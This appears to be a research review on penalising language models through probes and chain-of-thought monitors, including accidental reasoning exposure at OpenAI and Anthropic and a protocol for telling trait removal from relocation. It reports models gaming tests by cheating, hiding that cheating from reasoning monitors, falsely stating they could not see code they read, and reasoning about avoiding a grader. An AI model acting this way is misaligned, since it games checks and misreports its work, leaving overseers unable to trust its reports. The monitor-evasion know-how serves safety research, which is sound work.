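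In a language model, the same weights produce both the answers and the representations that a probe reads. Any update that makes an answer more or less likely can therefore also change those representations, even when training leaves out the detector's gradient, ∇D. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoids this, but the copy's beliefs stop developing. Byrnes's system would keep updating the beliefs while shielding them from the reward.

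| Arrangement | Gradient through the detector | Can the reward change what the detector reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the loss | Yes | Yes, directly |
| Reward, detector on the model in training | No | Yes, as a side effect, and through the words |
| Reward, detector on a frozen copy | No | Only through the words |
| Reward, separate beliefs and desires | No | Only through what the system chooses to do and think about |

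Byrnes first wrote that this loop creates no gradient that would undermine the detector, then added a correction on 13 February 2026. The correction returns to the earlier example of a system with two plans for deceiving, only one of which triggers the detector. No gradient would create the undetected plan if it didn't already exist, but if the system tried that plan by chance, the reward would make it try the plan again. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also receive a partial reward, and the system could then improve on it step by step.

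The correction brings Byrnes's proposal closer to Cundy and Gleave's result, where GRPO found and reinforced lies that the detector missed. As in Hochberg's model, the initial rarity of the undetected plan would not help much. Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed, because the reward can't directly rewrite the beliefs that a new plan would have to draw on.

Byrnes thinks that even people get around their own version of the detector. They may understand that someone is suffering or angry, yet learn to direct their attention so that this understanding no longer triggers the innate reaction.

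It is also unclear how to build such a system from a language model. One commenter suggests gradient routing, a method that restricts some training updates to chosen weights. Developers could use it to apply updates from a detector's reward only to the weights responsible for desires. The commenter points out that nobody knows whether language models have such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

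## Penalties on written reasoning, in experiments and by accident

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second language model can check this text for signs of a trait, such as a plan to cheat, and developers can subtract its score from the reward. Such monitors are easy to build because the reasoning is in ordinary language. But they cover only the written text, and the model also computes in its activations. As Anthropic noted in 2025, there is no particular reason why the written reasoning must match the process that produces the answer.

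A model may need to change very little to evade a text monitor. It has to reword a lie to evade a detector that reads answers, but if the detector reads the reasoning, the model can leave out the sentence that exposed the lie and give the same answer as before.

Whether a model can do a computation without writing out the steps depends on how many of them must happen in sequence. A model with 40 layers can perform roughly 40 sequential steps before it produces a token. Attention lets later tokens use earlier results, but each layer can read only what lower layers produced, so extra tokens alone don't allow a longer sequence. Writing down an intermediate result does allow one, because the result then re-enters the network at the first layer. A model may therefore be able to decide to tamper with a test without writing about it, but a plan with hundreds of dependent steps would probably have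 to be written out.

Anthropic relies on this limit in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The company has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning gives a complete picture, but it does think that if the text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model is probably not doing long sequential reasoning about it. Anthropic believes the model gains a little from writing meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, which suggests some unwritten computation, though almost all of it must run in parallel. The text could also carry a hidden code, so Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which would destroy most codes. The model solved the problems as well as before.

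### Cheating that disappears from the reasoning

The best-known experiment comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating, for example by making the tests succeed without writing the required function. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions. They then made the first monitor's verdict part of the reward.

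After a small amount of training with the penalty, the model became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without it. With further training, the model learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked harmless and no longer discussed the cheats.

Baker and colleagues could measure this because they also built a task with one simple loophole and an easy way to tell when the model used it. On that task, as Zvi describes the result, the penalised model cheated less than the unpenalised one but still fairly often, and the monitor did not catch its remaining cheats. In ordinary training, developers may have no such independent measure, and would see only that the monitor had stopped flagging cheats.

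A toy calculation shows how a penalty can help at first and fail later. Suppose that passing the tests gives a reward of 1, that cheating always passes and honest work passes 30% of the time, and that the monitor deducts 1 if the reasoning mentions the cheat. The average reward is then 0 for open cheating, 0.3 for honest work and 1 for cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

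| Round | Open cheating | Honest work | Unmentioned cheating | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 5 | 24% | 70% | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 72% | 74% |

The share of answers that raise an alarm falls throughout, from 60% to 2%, while cheating falls by half and then rises above its starting level. Honest work spreads first only because it is common at the start. These numbers are invented. Baker and colleagues' model did not end up cheating more than the unpenalised one, but the order of events was the same.

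Baker and colleagues let the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its commands or code edits, because they wanted to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. Josh Levy argues, in a comment summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that this made concealment the easiest option, since the model only had to clean up its reasoning and could cheat openly in its code. If the monitor had read both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising the cheat in both places. This is plausible, but Baker and colleagues did not run the comparison.

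Baker and colleagues' result is still closer to relocation than the results of most probe experiments. The trait earned reward and the model kept acting on it, but the evidence disappeared from the written reasoning that the detector monitored. The experiment did not establish how much computation moved. The model may need no deliberation to exploit a loophole it has already used thousands of times, so it may have stopped writing a sentence that it never needed. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

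### Grading only the answer

A developer following that advice might let a monitor read only the final output and leave the reasoning alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that training against such a monitor can still change the reasoning. An earlier account of the same research, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), describes the first experiments, in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B on text puzzles with a policy-gradient method and a penalty that depended only on the output.

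In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a device called a detector, then give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the model for using the word "detector" in the explanation. In some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning too, although they did not penalise it there.

A second puzzle more closely resembled reward hacking. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit the number to a checking program. The researchers had secretly altered the answers stored in the program, so a correct solution could not pass. The model could succeed only by changing the program or reading the stored answer from it. The researchers tried two penalties.

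- The first penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning as well, with no loss of performance, while the model went on reading the stored value. But it usually just wrote "answer" instead, which would not mislead a human reader.
- The second came from GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether the model's explanations talked about reading the program. The judge never saw the reasoning or the commands. Early in training, the reasoning openly mentioned reading the program. Later, the model worked on the puzzle again in its reasoning and left the program out. In many outputs it also stated that it could not see the code, in the same turn in which it read it.

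The second case is more worrying because someone reading the reasoning would miss something the model was doing. The penalty lowered the judge's score for open discussion in the reasoning from about 0.32 to about 0.13, but it also lowered the pass rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. One critic suggested that rewards for concealment might therefore be uncompetitive. A researcher on the project replied with a run four times as long, in which the score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so more training may recover some of the lost performance.

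#### Two ways for the penalty to spread

One explanation is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training the model to avoid a subject in its output may teach it to avoid the subject everywhere. This effect should be weaker in models that distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, and a 4-billion-parameter model may hardly distinguish them.

The other explanation is that the output depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the output mentions the cheat 80% of the time when the reasoning has mentioned it, and 10% of the time otherwise. If each mention in the output carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the cheat and 0.1 when it doesn't. Training applies the reward to the reasoning as well as the output, so it makes reasoning that omits the cheat more common, even though no monitor has read the reasoning.

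In symbols, let T be the task reward and P the penalty on the output. Let g_r be the gradient that makes the sampled reasoning more likely, and g_o the gradient that makes the output more likely given that reasoning. For one sample, the usual update is

update = (T − P) × g_r + (T − P) × g_o

The term −P × g_r penalises reasoning that tends to lead to a penalised output. The researchers' remedy is to delete it:

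update = T × g_r + (T − P) × g_o

Reasoning then earns credit only for helping with the task. In the example, open and silent reasoning would earn equal credit if they led to the same pass rate.

This doesn't stop the first kind of spread, because g_o still changes weights that the reasoning uses. To prevent it, the researchers use two models, one that writes the reasoning and another that reads it and writes the output. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, had proposed a similar arrangement. In the first experiments, separate models sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied greatly between runs. This would be expected if the other kind of spread still occurred, because training with the penalty still rewarded the reasoning model for text that led to acceptable outputs. Two models need at most twice the computing power of one, and in one setting the runs took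 30% longer.

According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the two remedies together give a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. They remove a pressure that developers may not know they are applying, but they do not restore information that the model never wrote down.

The early experiments were limited to one small model, a cheat that needs almost no reasoning, tasks that required cheating, and penalties on the words that revealed it. A commenter adds that leaving something out differs from encoding it. If a model needs written steps to carry out a plan, it can't omit them and would have to disguise them. There is no evidence from these experiments that the model learned to do that. But another commenter reports that after a penalty on certain names, a model replaced them with nicknames or filler text, did the same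 with names it had not met in training, and sometimes used the substitutes to carry information it needed.

### When reasoning stays readable

Some experiments have put pressure on written reasoning without making it less informative. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a rule for predicting when such pressure will make reasoning less informative and when it won't. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning text, then ask whether an honest description of the computation needed for a good output would also score well on the second part.

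| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Cheating earns reward, but mentioning it is penalised | Worse |
| Orthogonal | The reasoning must be in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | The text earns reward for sound steps that lead to a correct answer | Better |

Researchers classified a set of training tasks in advance, trained language models on them, and measured how well a monitor could follow the reasoning afterwards. Conflicting rewards made monitoring worse, as the researchers had predicted, but were also hard to optimise. Models seem to start with a strong tendency to write down the steps they use, which takes considerable pressure to overcome.

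Baker and colleagues' experiment belongs in the first row. The island puzzles do too if we extend the rule to penalties on outputs, which affect the reasoning indirectly. The rule resembles the condition for probes, that a penalty is more dangerous if the task rewards the trait. To apply the rule, developers need to know which computations earn a high reward, but in a large training run they often discover a loophole only after a model has used it. For example, a penalty for unclear writing might seem orthogonal, yet conflict with the task whenever a grader gives low scores to descriptions of the best strategy.

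In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, Anthropic tested more directly how hard it is for a model to hide its reasoning. It deliberately rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for succeeding at a covert task in code without alerting monitors. When one monitor read the finished work and another read the reasoning, the model did not learn to use its reasoning to do better at the task without alerting the second monitor. This supports Levy's point that the choice of what the monitors see matters. The result would also be expected from the limit on unwritten steps if the task required real planning, which Baker and colleagues' cheats may not have required. But a failure to learn within one training budget doesn't show that a longer run or a more capable model would also fail.

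### OpenAI's accidental graders

The deliberate experiments used far less training than a commercial model receives. Accidents at two companies have since exposed the reasoning of deployed models to the systems that calculate their rewards. These accidents serve as natural experiments, although most lack a comparison run.

OpenAI built an automatic system to look for such errors, applied it to past training runs, and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models. A grader is a language model that scores answers, and its scores affect the reward. OpenAI described the findings in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and shared a draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences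 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It found no easily measurable difference between scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning. The monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

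Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that an average could stay constant even if a rare and important kind of admission disappeared.

The reviewer asks readers to suppose that the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected samples, and that the grader penalized only those samples. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 samples in every million. During training, the model might learn not to mention these goals, while its reasoning about everything else stayed the same.

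The monitorability score would barely change. If the reasoning revealed the model's behaviour in 9,000 of 10,000 test cases, and ten of those depended on the admissions that disappeared, the score would fall from 90.0% to 89.9%. Chance alone would typically shift it by about 0.3 points. A test of other behaviour might contain no such cases.

The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough either. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different instructions. The reviewer thinks those two might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. A small share of a frontier training run can also still be a lot of training. If the run used ten trillion tokens in total, as the reviewer guesses, 1% of the exposed 1.5% is 1.5 billion tokens, plausibly more reinforcement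 learning than in almost any published study of how quickly monitoring breaks down.

OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may simply have read enough transcripts. If an admission occurs once in 1,000 samples, reading 3,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI also reported experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI tracked, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. After the reviewer's first draft, OpenAI added answers to the most important open questions.

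The reviewer finds the experiments compelling for the properties they covered, but notes that different properties may change at different speeds. Whether a model occasionally admits to a bad motive could be much more sensitive to training than how confident it sounds. The reviewer suggests repeating the experiments with such properties, and estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to suppress such admissions because of the accident.

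Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. But it would no longer contain evidence about the model's motives, which might otherwise have led OpenAI to investigate before any harm occurred. This case is hard to classify as removal or relocation, because a model that no longer mentions a goal may have lost it or may still have it, and OpenAI could not determine which from either of its main measurements.

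### Anthropic's repeated disclosures

In several incidents, Anthropic's reward system could see a model's reasoning. The earliest in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* involved Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a larger error, which had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes were limited to operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

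Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revised the estimates and added newer models. The figures give the share of training episodes in which the reasoning leaked into the reward calculation. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes them and describes them as lower bounds.

| Claude model | Affected episodes |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
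| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed almost all leaks were closed, and then found more. These percentages measure how often the reasoning was exposed to scoring, not how much it affected the score. Reward code that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total may receive the reasoning without using it. The reasoning is more likely to affect the score from a preference model, which rates text by how good it seems, and Anthropic says preference models saw the reasoning in some cases.

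Most of the exposure would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 look clean is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of episodes. Developers could search for rarer leaks automatically by altering only the reasoning in a sample and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that building a process to catch faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

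#### What changed in Mythos Preview

In its April update, Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The paraphrase test found no sign of a hidden code in mathematics, but it can't detect thoughts that the model leaves out. Tests of whether a model can keep a secret are more relevant. On SHADE-Arena, which instructs a model to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains.

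Other tests showed no consistent change. On a similar internal benchmark, Mythos Preview was slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. In long conversations designed to extract a secret password, it did worse than Opus 4.6. According to Zvi, the August report still accepts, citing SHADE-Arena, that the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, but it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

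The SHADE-Arena result can't by itself establish the cause. Mythos Preview is much more capable than the models before it, which could also give it more control over what it writes. Opus 4.6 had some exposure too, so it isn't a clean baseline. A second training run without the leak, like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5.4 Instant, would separate these explanations, but Anthropic reports no such run for Mythos Preview.

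A detector that reads a model's activations can pick up information that a text monitor misses. Interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without saying so in its written reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a training episode in which the model's activations, but not its text, showed reasoning about how to avoid detection by a grader. These findings don't show that the leak caused the information to move from the text to the activations, since the model may never have written it down.

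Training may also have discouraged open reasoning in other ways. Anthropic starts each model's training partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could learn to leave such content out without any new penalty. Mythos Preview also sometimes includes text that resembles its private reasoning in its replies to users. Training on those replies could affect the private reasoning, much as the penalty on outputs did in the island puzzle.

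Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks these indirect routes matter more than the accidents. He guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the reasoning. He thinks this happened mostly through the weak separation between thinking and output. He also expects such training to change a model's tendency to write down thoughts it doesn't need to write more than its ability to think without text. If so, the accidents would mainly have removed the incidental remarks that reveal a model's motives, and long plans would still show in the reasoning.

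A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning differently in programming than in the three kinds of task affected by the leak. If the model learned from the leak to write less openly, the effect should be strongest in those three, where the reward code had access to its reasoning. A difference would be good evidence that the leak was responsible, but finding none would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned on office tasks could have spread to programming.

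## How to test whether an equivalent trait has come back

A trait has come back if the trained network contains a computation equivalent to the original. Two computations are equivalent if they have the same effect on the network's behaviour across a wide range of situations, including ones the training did not cover. The definition can't depend on directions, layers or neurons, because those change when a trait relocates.

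The effect is a difference between two measurements. Let b(x) be the chance that a model misleads the user in situation x, and b₀(x) the chance when experimenters block the computation and change nothing else. The effect in that situation is

e(x) = b(x) − b₀(x)

Suppose a model's habit of misleading users has an effect of 0.8 on questions about money, 0.8 on medicine and 0.6 on law, and developers penalise the habit only on money questions. If the effects are then 0, 0.7 and 0.6, most of the trait remains, even if it now lies along a different direction. If all three are 0, the trait is gone in these situations, even if a probe can still detect something related to it. If testers can't find the computation to block, they can get b₀(x) from a comparable model that never had the trait.

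*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard. It would allow a model that screens job applications to represent each applicant's gender, provided that changing only the gender would not change the applicant's score.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard for unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. For example, a method has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949 only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the other year been correct. This standard suits dangerous knowledge, which somebody might later recover, but it is too strict for dishonesty, because an honest model also has to represent what is false. The definition by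 behaviour, however, misses a dormant trait, which has no effect until a little more training revives it. Testers can close this gap by also testing the model's behaviour after some ordinary further training.

### Why a silent detector and good behaviour are not enough

Kaleem (2026) tested in *Compared to What?* whether common measures can distinguish hidden information from absent information. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then built versions of the models with a known internal state.

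- The *present* model had learned all the facts.
- The *absent* model had never seen the facts about 48 of the people.
- The *suppressed* models had learned all the facts, and further training then discouraged the answers about those 48 people. This training could change only the upper layers, so the lower layers still encoded the facts.

For each measure, Kaleem calculated how well the scores for the 48 people separated a suppressed model from the absent model. Answer accuracy gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, even with reworded questions. An auditor who tested only behaviour would have concluded that the suppressed models had lost facts that they certainly contained. Newly fitted linear probes at the last layer separated the models better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89.

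A detector can find nothing even though the model still has the trait. Fel and colleagues trained the image model DINOv2 to classify birds as land birds or water birds, using pictures in which water birds always had water backgrounds and land birds always had land backgrounds. They penalised the model for relying on the direction that represented the background. When they kept this direction fixed, the model began to encode the background along other directions.

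The background predicted the class perfectly in the training pictures, so accuracy on them could not show which cue the model used. The test pictures also included land birds over water and water birds over land. Accuracy on the worst combination was 51.6% without a penalty, and between 93% and 97.7% with last-layer penalties that tracked the background direction as it moved.

### The protocol

An experiment that can separate removal from relocation needs six steps.

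1. Choose a trait whose true value the experimenters know in every case. Install it in a model, or find a model that has it, and confirm it outside the training data.
2. Build reference models like Kaleem's, with the trait present, absent and deliberately hidden. Discard any measure that can't tell the hidden trait from the absent one.
3. Before training, divide the detectors into those that will supply the penalty and those held out for checking.
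4. Train at least three arms from the same starting model: one with a penalty on the trait, one with no penalty, and one with an equally strong penalty on an irrelevant feature. Use the same data and number of steps, with several random seeds and learning rates.
5. Run every arm on two versions of the task, one with a trait-free solution and one without.
6. Compare the arms at the same level of task performance, using new behavioural tests, fresh probes, interventions and relearning.

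As with the small networks, the version with no trait-free solution shows whether training can hide the trait, and the version that has one shows how often training removes it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* already carried out part of this plan by comparing frozen, updated and retrained probes and measuring behaviour separately.

Matching performance matters because a badly damaged model may lose a trait along with its other abilities. Kaleem compared models at the earliest point where they got at most 15% of the targeted facts right, kept at least 80% of their accuracy on the other facts, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text. With some unlearning methods, the models never reached this point.

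The reference models also expose errors in the tests. Kaleem's earlier code padded short prompts incorrectly, which made a model that had learned every fact appear to know just over a third of them.

### A trait that is really there

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector is correct not to flag the sentence, and an experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the lying has moved to a form that is harder to detect.

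This problem may affect many existing test models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, including one kind that treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the written reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief.

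The researchers had trained the models on such reasoning, so the models could have produced it by reflex. They therefore tested whether the belief influenced tasks that never mention it. For example, when a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model has to choose between masculine and feminine forms. On such tasks, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat the user as male, did so 49% of the time.

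Three detectors that read activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the models told to lie. No penalty was involved, so a detector doing poorly after a penalty is poor evidence that the trait has moved, unless the detector worked on that kind of lie beforehand. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected conversations with revealing reasoning, which favoured this judge.

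They point out that checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test models whose lies are detectable somewhere. Tasks like the translation reduce this problem because they need no detector. A trait based on a meaningless rule, such as treating users differently according to an arbitrary ID number, reduces it further, because a model without the trait has no reason to compute the rule.

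Experimenters who study models playing a role also have to decide whether the model's belief or the character's counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. Under this definition, if a model playing a flat-earther says the earth is flat, that counts as a lie.

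### Detectors that share a mistake

A held-out detector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on examples that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. One set separated truth from obedience to instructions. The model was told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the examples paired a correct answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". Other sets separated truth from how likely the text was and from what a character in the prompt believed. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. If two probes both track obedience, both could stop flagging outputs after training with a penalty, and their agreement would not be evidence about lying.

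Aliasing is a more extreme case, in which two properties always coincide in the data used to fit a probe. It explains the AUROC of 0.006 in the game of allies and rivals, where Jayabahu had fitted the probe only on conversations with allies. Ally-fitted probes also scored 0.015 and 0.019 on two models that Jayabahu had instructed, but not trained, to deceive rivals, so the low score alone doesn't show that training taught the model to hide the truth.

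A probe fitted on both honest and deceptive conversations might only be detecting a copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had the model work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, such a probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and perfectly in deeper layers, so it was probably detecting something the model had computed. The remedy of fitting probes on both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught deceiving.

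One proposal is to measure directly how much detectors' mistakes overlap. Researchers would take models with known hidden misbehaviour, train them against one of several auditing methods, and measure how much less often the models misbehave and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

A fall in the second measurement doesn't always mean that the trait has become harder to detect. Suppose that before training, a model misbehaves in 100 cases and a held-out method catches 80. After training, the model misbehaves in 25 of those cases and the method catches 10, so the share caught falls from 80% to 40%. The remaining cases may have become harder to detect. But if the method also missed the 15 uncaught cases before training, it still catches every remaining case it caught before, and the share fell because training removed more of the easy ones. Comparing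 the same cases before and after training distinguishes these explanations.

### Changes that training causes without a penalty

The arm without a penalty measures drift, which can be large. In the chat models that refused less after Cao and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless data, the frozen harmfulness probe kept 0.38 of its original separation at the last token before the answer, while a refitted probe kept 0.67. Roughly half of the loss therefore came from a change in how the models represented the information, and a new linear probe could not recover the rest. If these models had been trained against a probe, researchers might have attributed both drops to the penalty.

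Cao and colleagues also froze a probe for whether a request was longer than usual, which is unrelated to harm. This probe kept 0.58 of its separation at the same token in those models, and 0.72 in models that refused as much as before, where the harmfulness probe kept 0.87. Drift therefore affected this position in general, but the loss of the harmfulness signal followed the loss of refusals much more closely than the loss of the length signal did. The frozen harmfulness probe lost no separation at the end of the user's request.

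*Represented but misread* (2026) describes a similar difference between positions after ordinary post-training, which turns a basic language model into an assistant. Probe results on the text under discussion changed little, but in four of six model families, new probes decoded less at the position where the answer forms. Testers should therefore compare the arms at several positions.

Longer training can disable a frozen probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers then fitted an affine map, a linear transformation plus a constant shift, between the old and new activations for the same inputs. Fitting the map required no labels, and the map restored the probes in all nine cases. If a probe recovers this way, the information it detected is still there but is encoded differently. With a different training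 objective, newly trained probes also failed, which suggests that the information was gone.

Measuring how far the activations have moved doesn't help. Kaleem tried counting a change as specific to the targeted facts if their activations moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for other facts. A GPT-2 model failed this test even though LEACE had erased all the linearly readable information from it, and a suppressed Qwen model passed even though its lower layers still held every fact.

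The arm with an irrelevant penalty shows whether any kind of interference would have had the same effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a similar control for blocking directions. Blocking a suspected group of directions left no misaligned answers among 2,100, while blocking a random group of the same size left 27.5% misaligned, so the effect depended on which directions were blocked. But with the suspected directions blocked, the model also showed none of the narrow bad behaviour that its training data taught, compared with 89% in the control. The edit may therefore have blocked both the narrow behaviour and the broad trait instead of separating them.

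The learning rate needs a separate control. When researchers install a habit in a model and then train it on unrelated good behaviour, the habit sometimes vanishes at a high learning rate but survives at a tenth of that rate, even over far more than ten times as many steps. If the penalised arm uses the higher rate, researchers will attribute to the penalty an effect that ordinary training would have produced. High rates can also damage the model's abilities, which is another reason to compare arms at matched performance.

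### New behavioural tests

Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, proposes an experiment that measures behaviour the training doesn't cover. The model often misbehaves on a set of "deployment" tasks and only occasionally on a set of "test" tasks. Researchers train it to behave well on the test tasks where they caught it misbehaving, check on a third "usefulness" set that it is still as capable, and then measure how often it misbehaves on the deployment tasks. A large drop would mean that the training also changed behaviour outside the cases where the model was caught.

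Clymer would also vary how hard it is for the model to recognise deployment. The sign of deployment could be the number 2024 in the prompt, a user who pays for the service, or news headlines from after 2023. Researchers could measure the difficulty by asking the model which of two examples is more likely to come from deployment.

Clymer expects more of the misbehaviour to disappear as recognition gets harder, on the hypothesis that "propensities flip faster than capabilities". A few examples may be enough to change what a model tends to do, whereas hiding well in many situations may require new skills that take many steps to learn. The hypothesis gives a reason to doubt earlier experiments in which a hidden habit survived training, because a model can easily recognise a fixed word in the prompt without learning a new skill. Clymer's document is a plan without results. It covers training on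 examples of good behaviour, but researchers could use the same design with a penalty from a detector.

Behavioural tests miss rare triggers. If a model behaves well in 300 varied tests, it probably misbehaves in less than 1% of similar situations, but the tests don't show how it behaves in situations they never create.

Answer probabilities can reveal more than the answers themselves. A model that never learned where somebody was born shouldn't rank the true city below the others, but every model that Kaleem trained to forget ranked it there. The smallest average gap from the never-taught model was about 8 nats, which makes the right answer roughly 3,000 times less likely. Some of this was general damage, because probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about, but they always fell more for the targeted people. A model that is far less likely to produce a certain kind of lie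 than a model that never had the trait would be suspect for the same reason. But the gap only shows that training suppressed something. It doesn't measure how much remains, because it appeared both in models that certainly kept the facts and in models where probes found nothing.

### Fresh probes at every layer

Fel and colleagues arrange detectors by how much of the original probe they let change:

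- the original probe
- a refitted linear probe at the same layer
- a non-linear probe at the same layer
- a probe at another layer
- a separate model that reads only the input or output, which can't show what the trained model itself represents

They showed the value of this order by applying LEACE to the background at layer 9 of their bird classifier. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe's to 0.59, but a non-linear probe's stayed above 0.98, and linear probes recovered within two layers. Someone who had tested only linear probes at layer 9 would have concluded that the background information was gone.

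*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a non-linear probe can also detect a trait that the model lacks. One check is to fit the same kind of probe to the model that never had the trait, where any success comes from the probe itself or from clues in the input. Kaleem also tested each probe only on prompts about people who were absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising names.

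Even a full set of probes can miss traces of what a model learned. Two unlearning methods reduced probe accuracy on Kaleem's Qwen model almost to the level of a model that was never taught the facts. At the tested layer three quarters of the way up, the AUROC between the unlearned and never-taught models was only 0.54. Yet the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than the never-taught model learned them. Kaleem concludes that developers should not stop as soon as probe accuracy reaches chance.

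### Changing the candidate representation

When a fresh probe finds a candidate representation of the trait, testers can check whether the model uses it by activation patching, which means copying the representation from a run with the trait into a run without it. They should do this in new situations as well as the training ones, and repeat it with random directions of the same size. If the copied representation changes the behaviour and the random directions do not, the model is probably using what the probe found.

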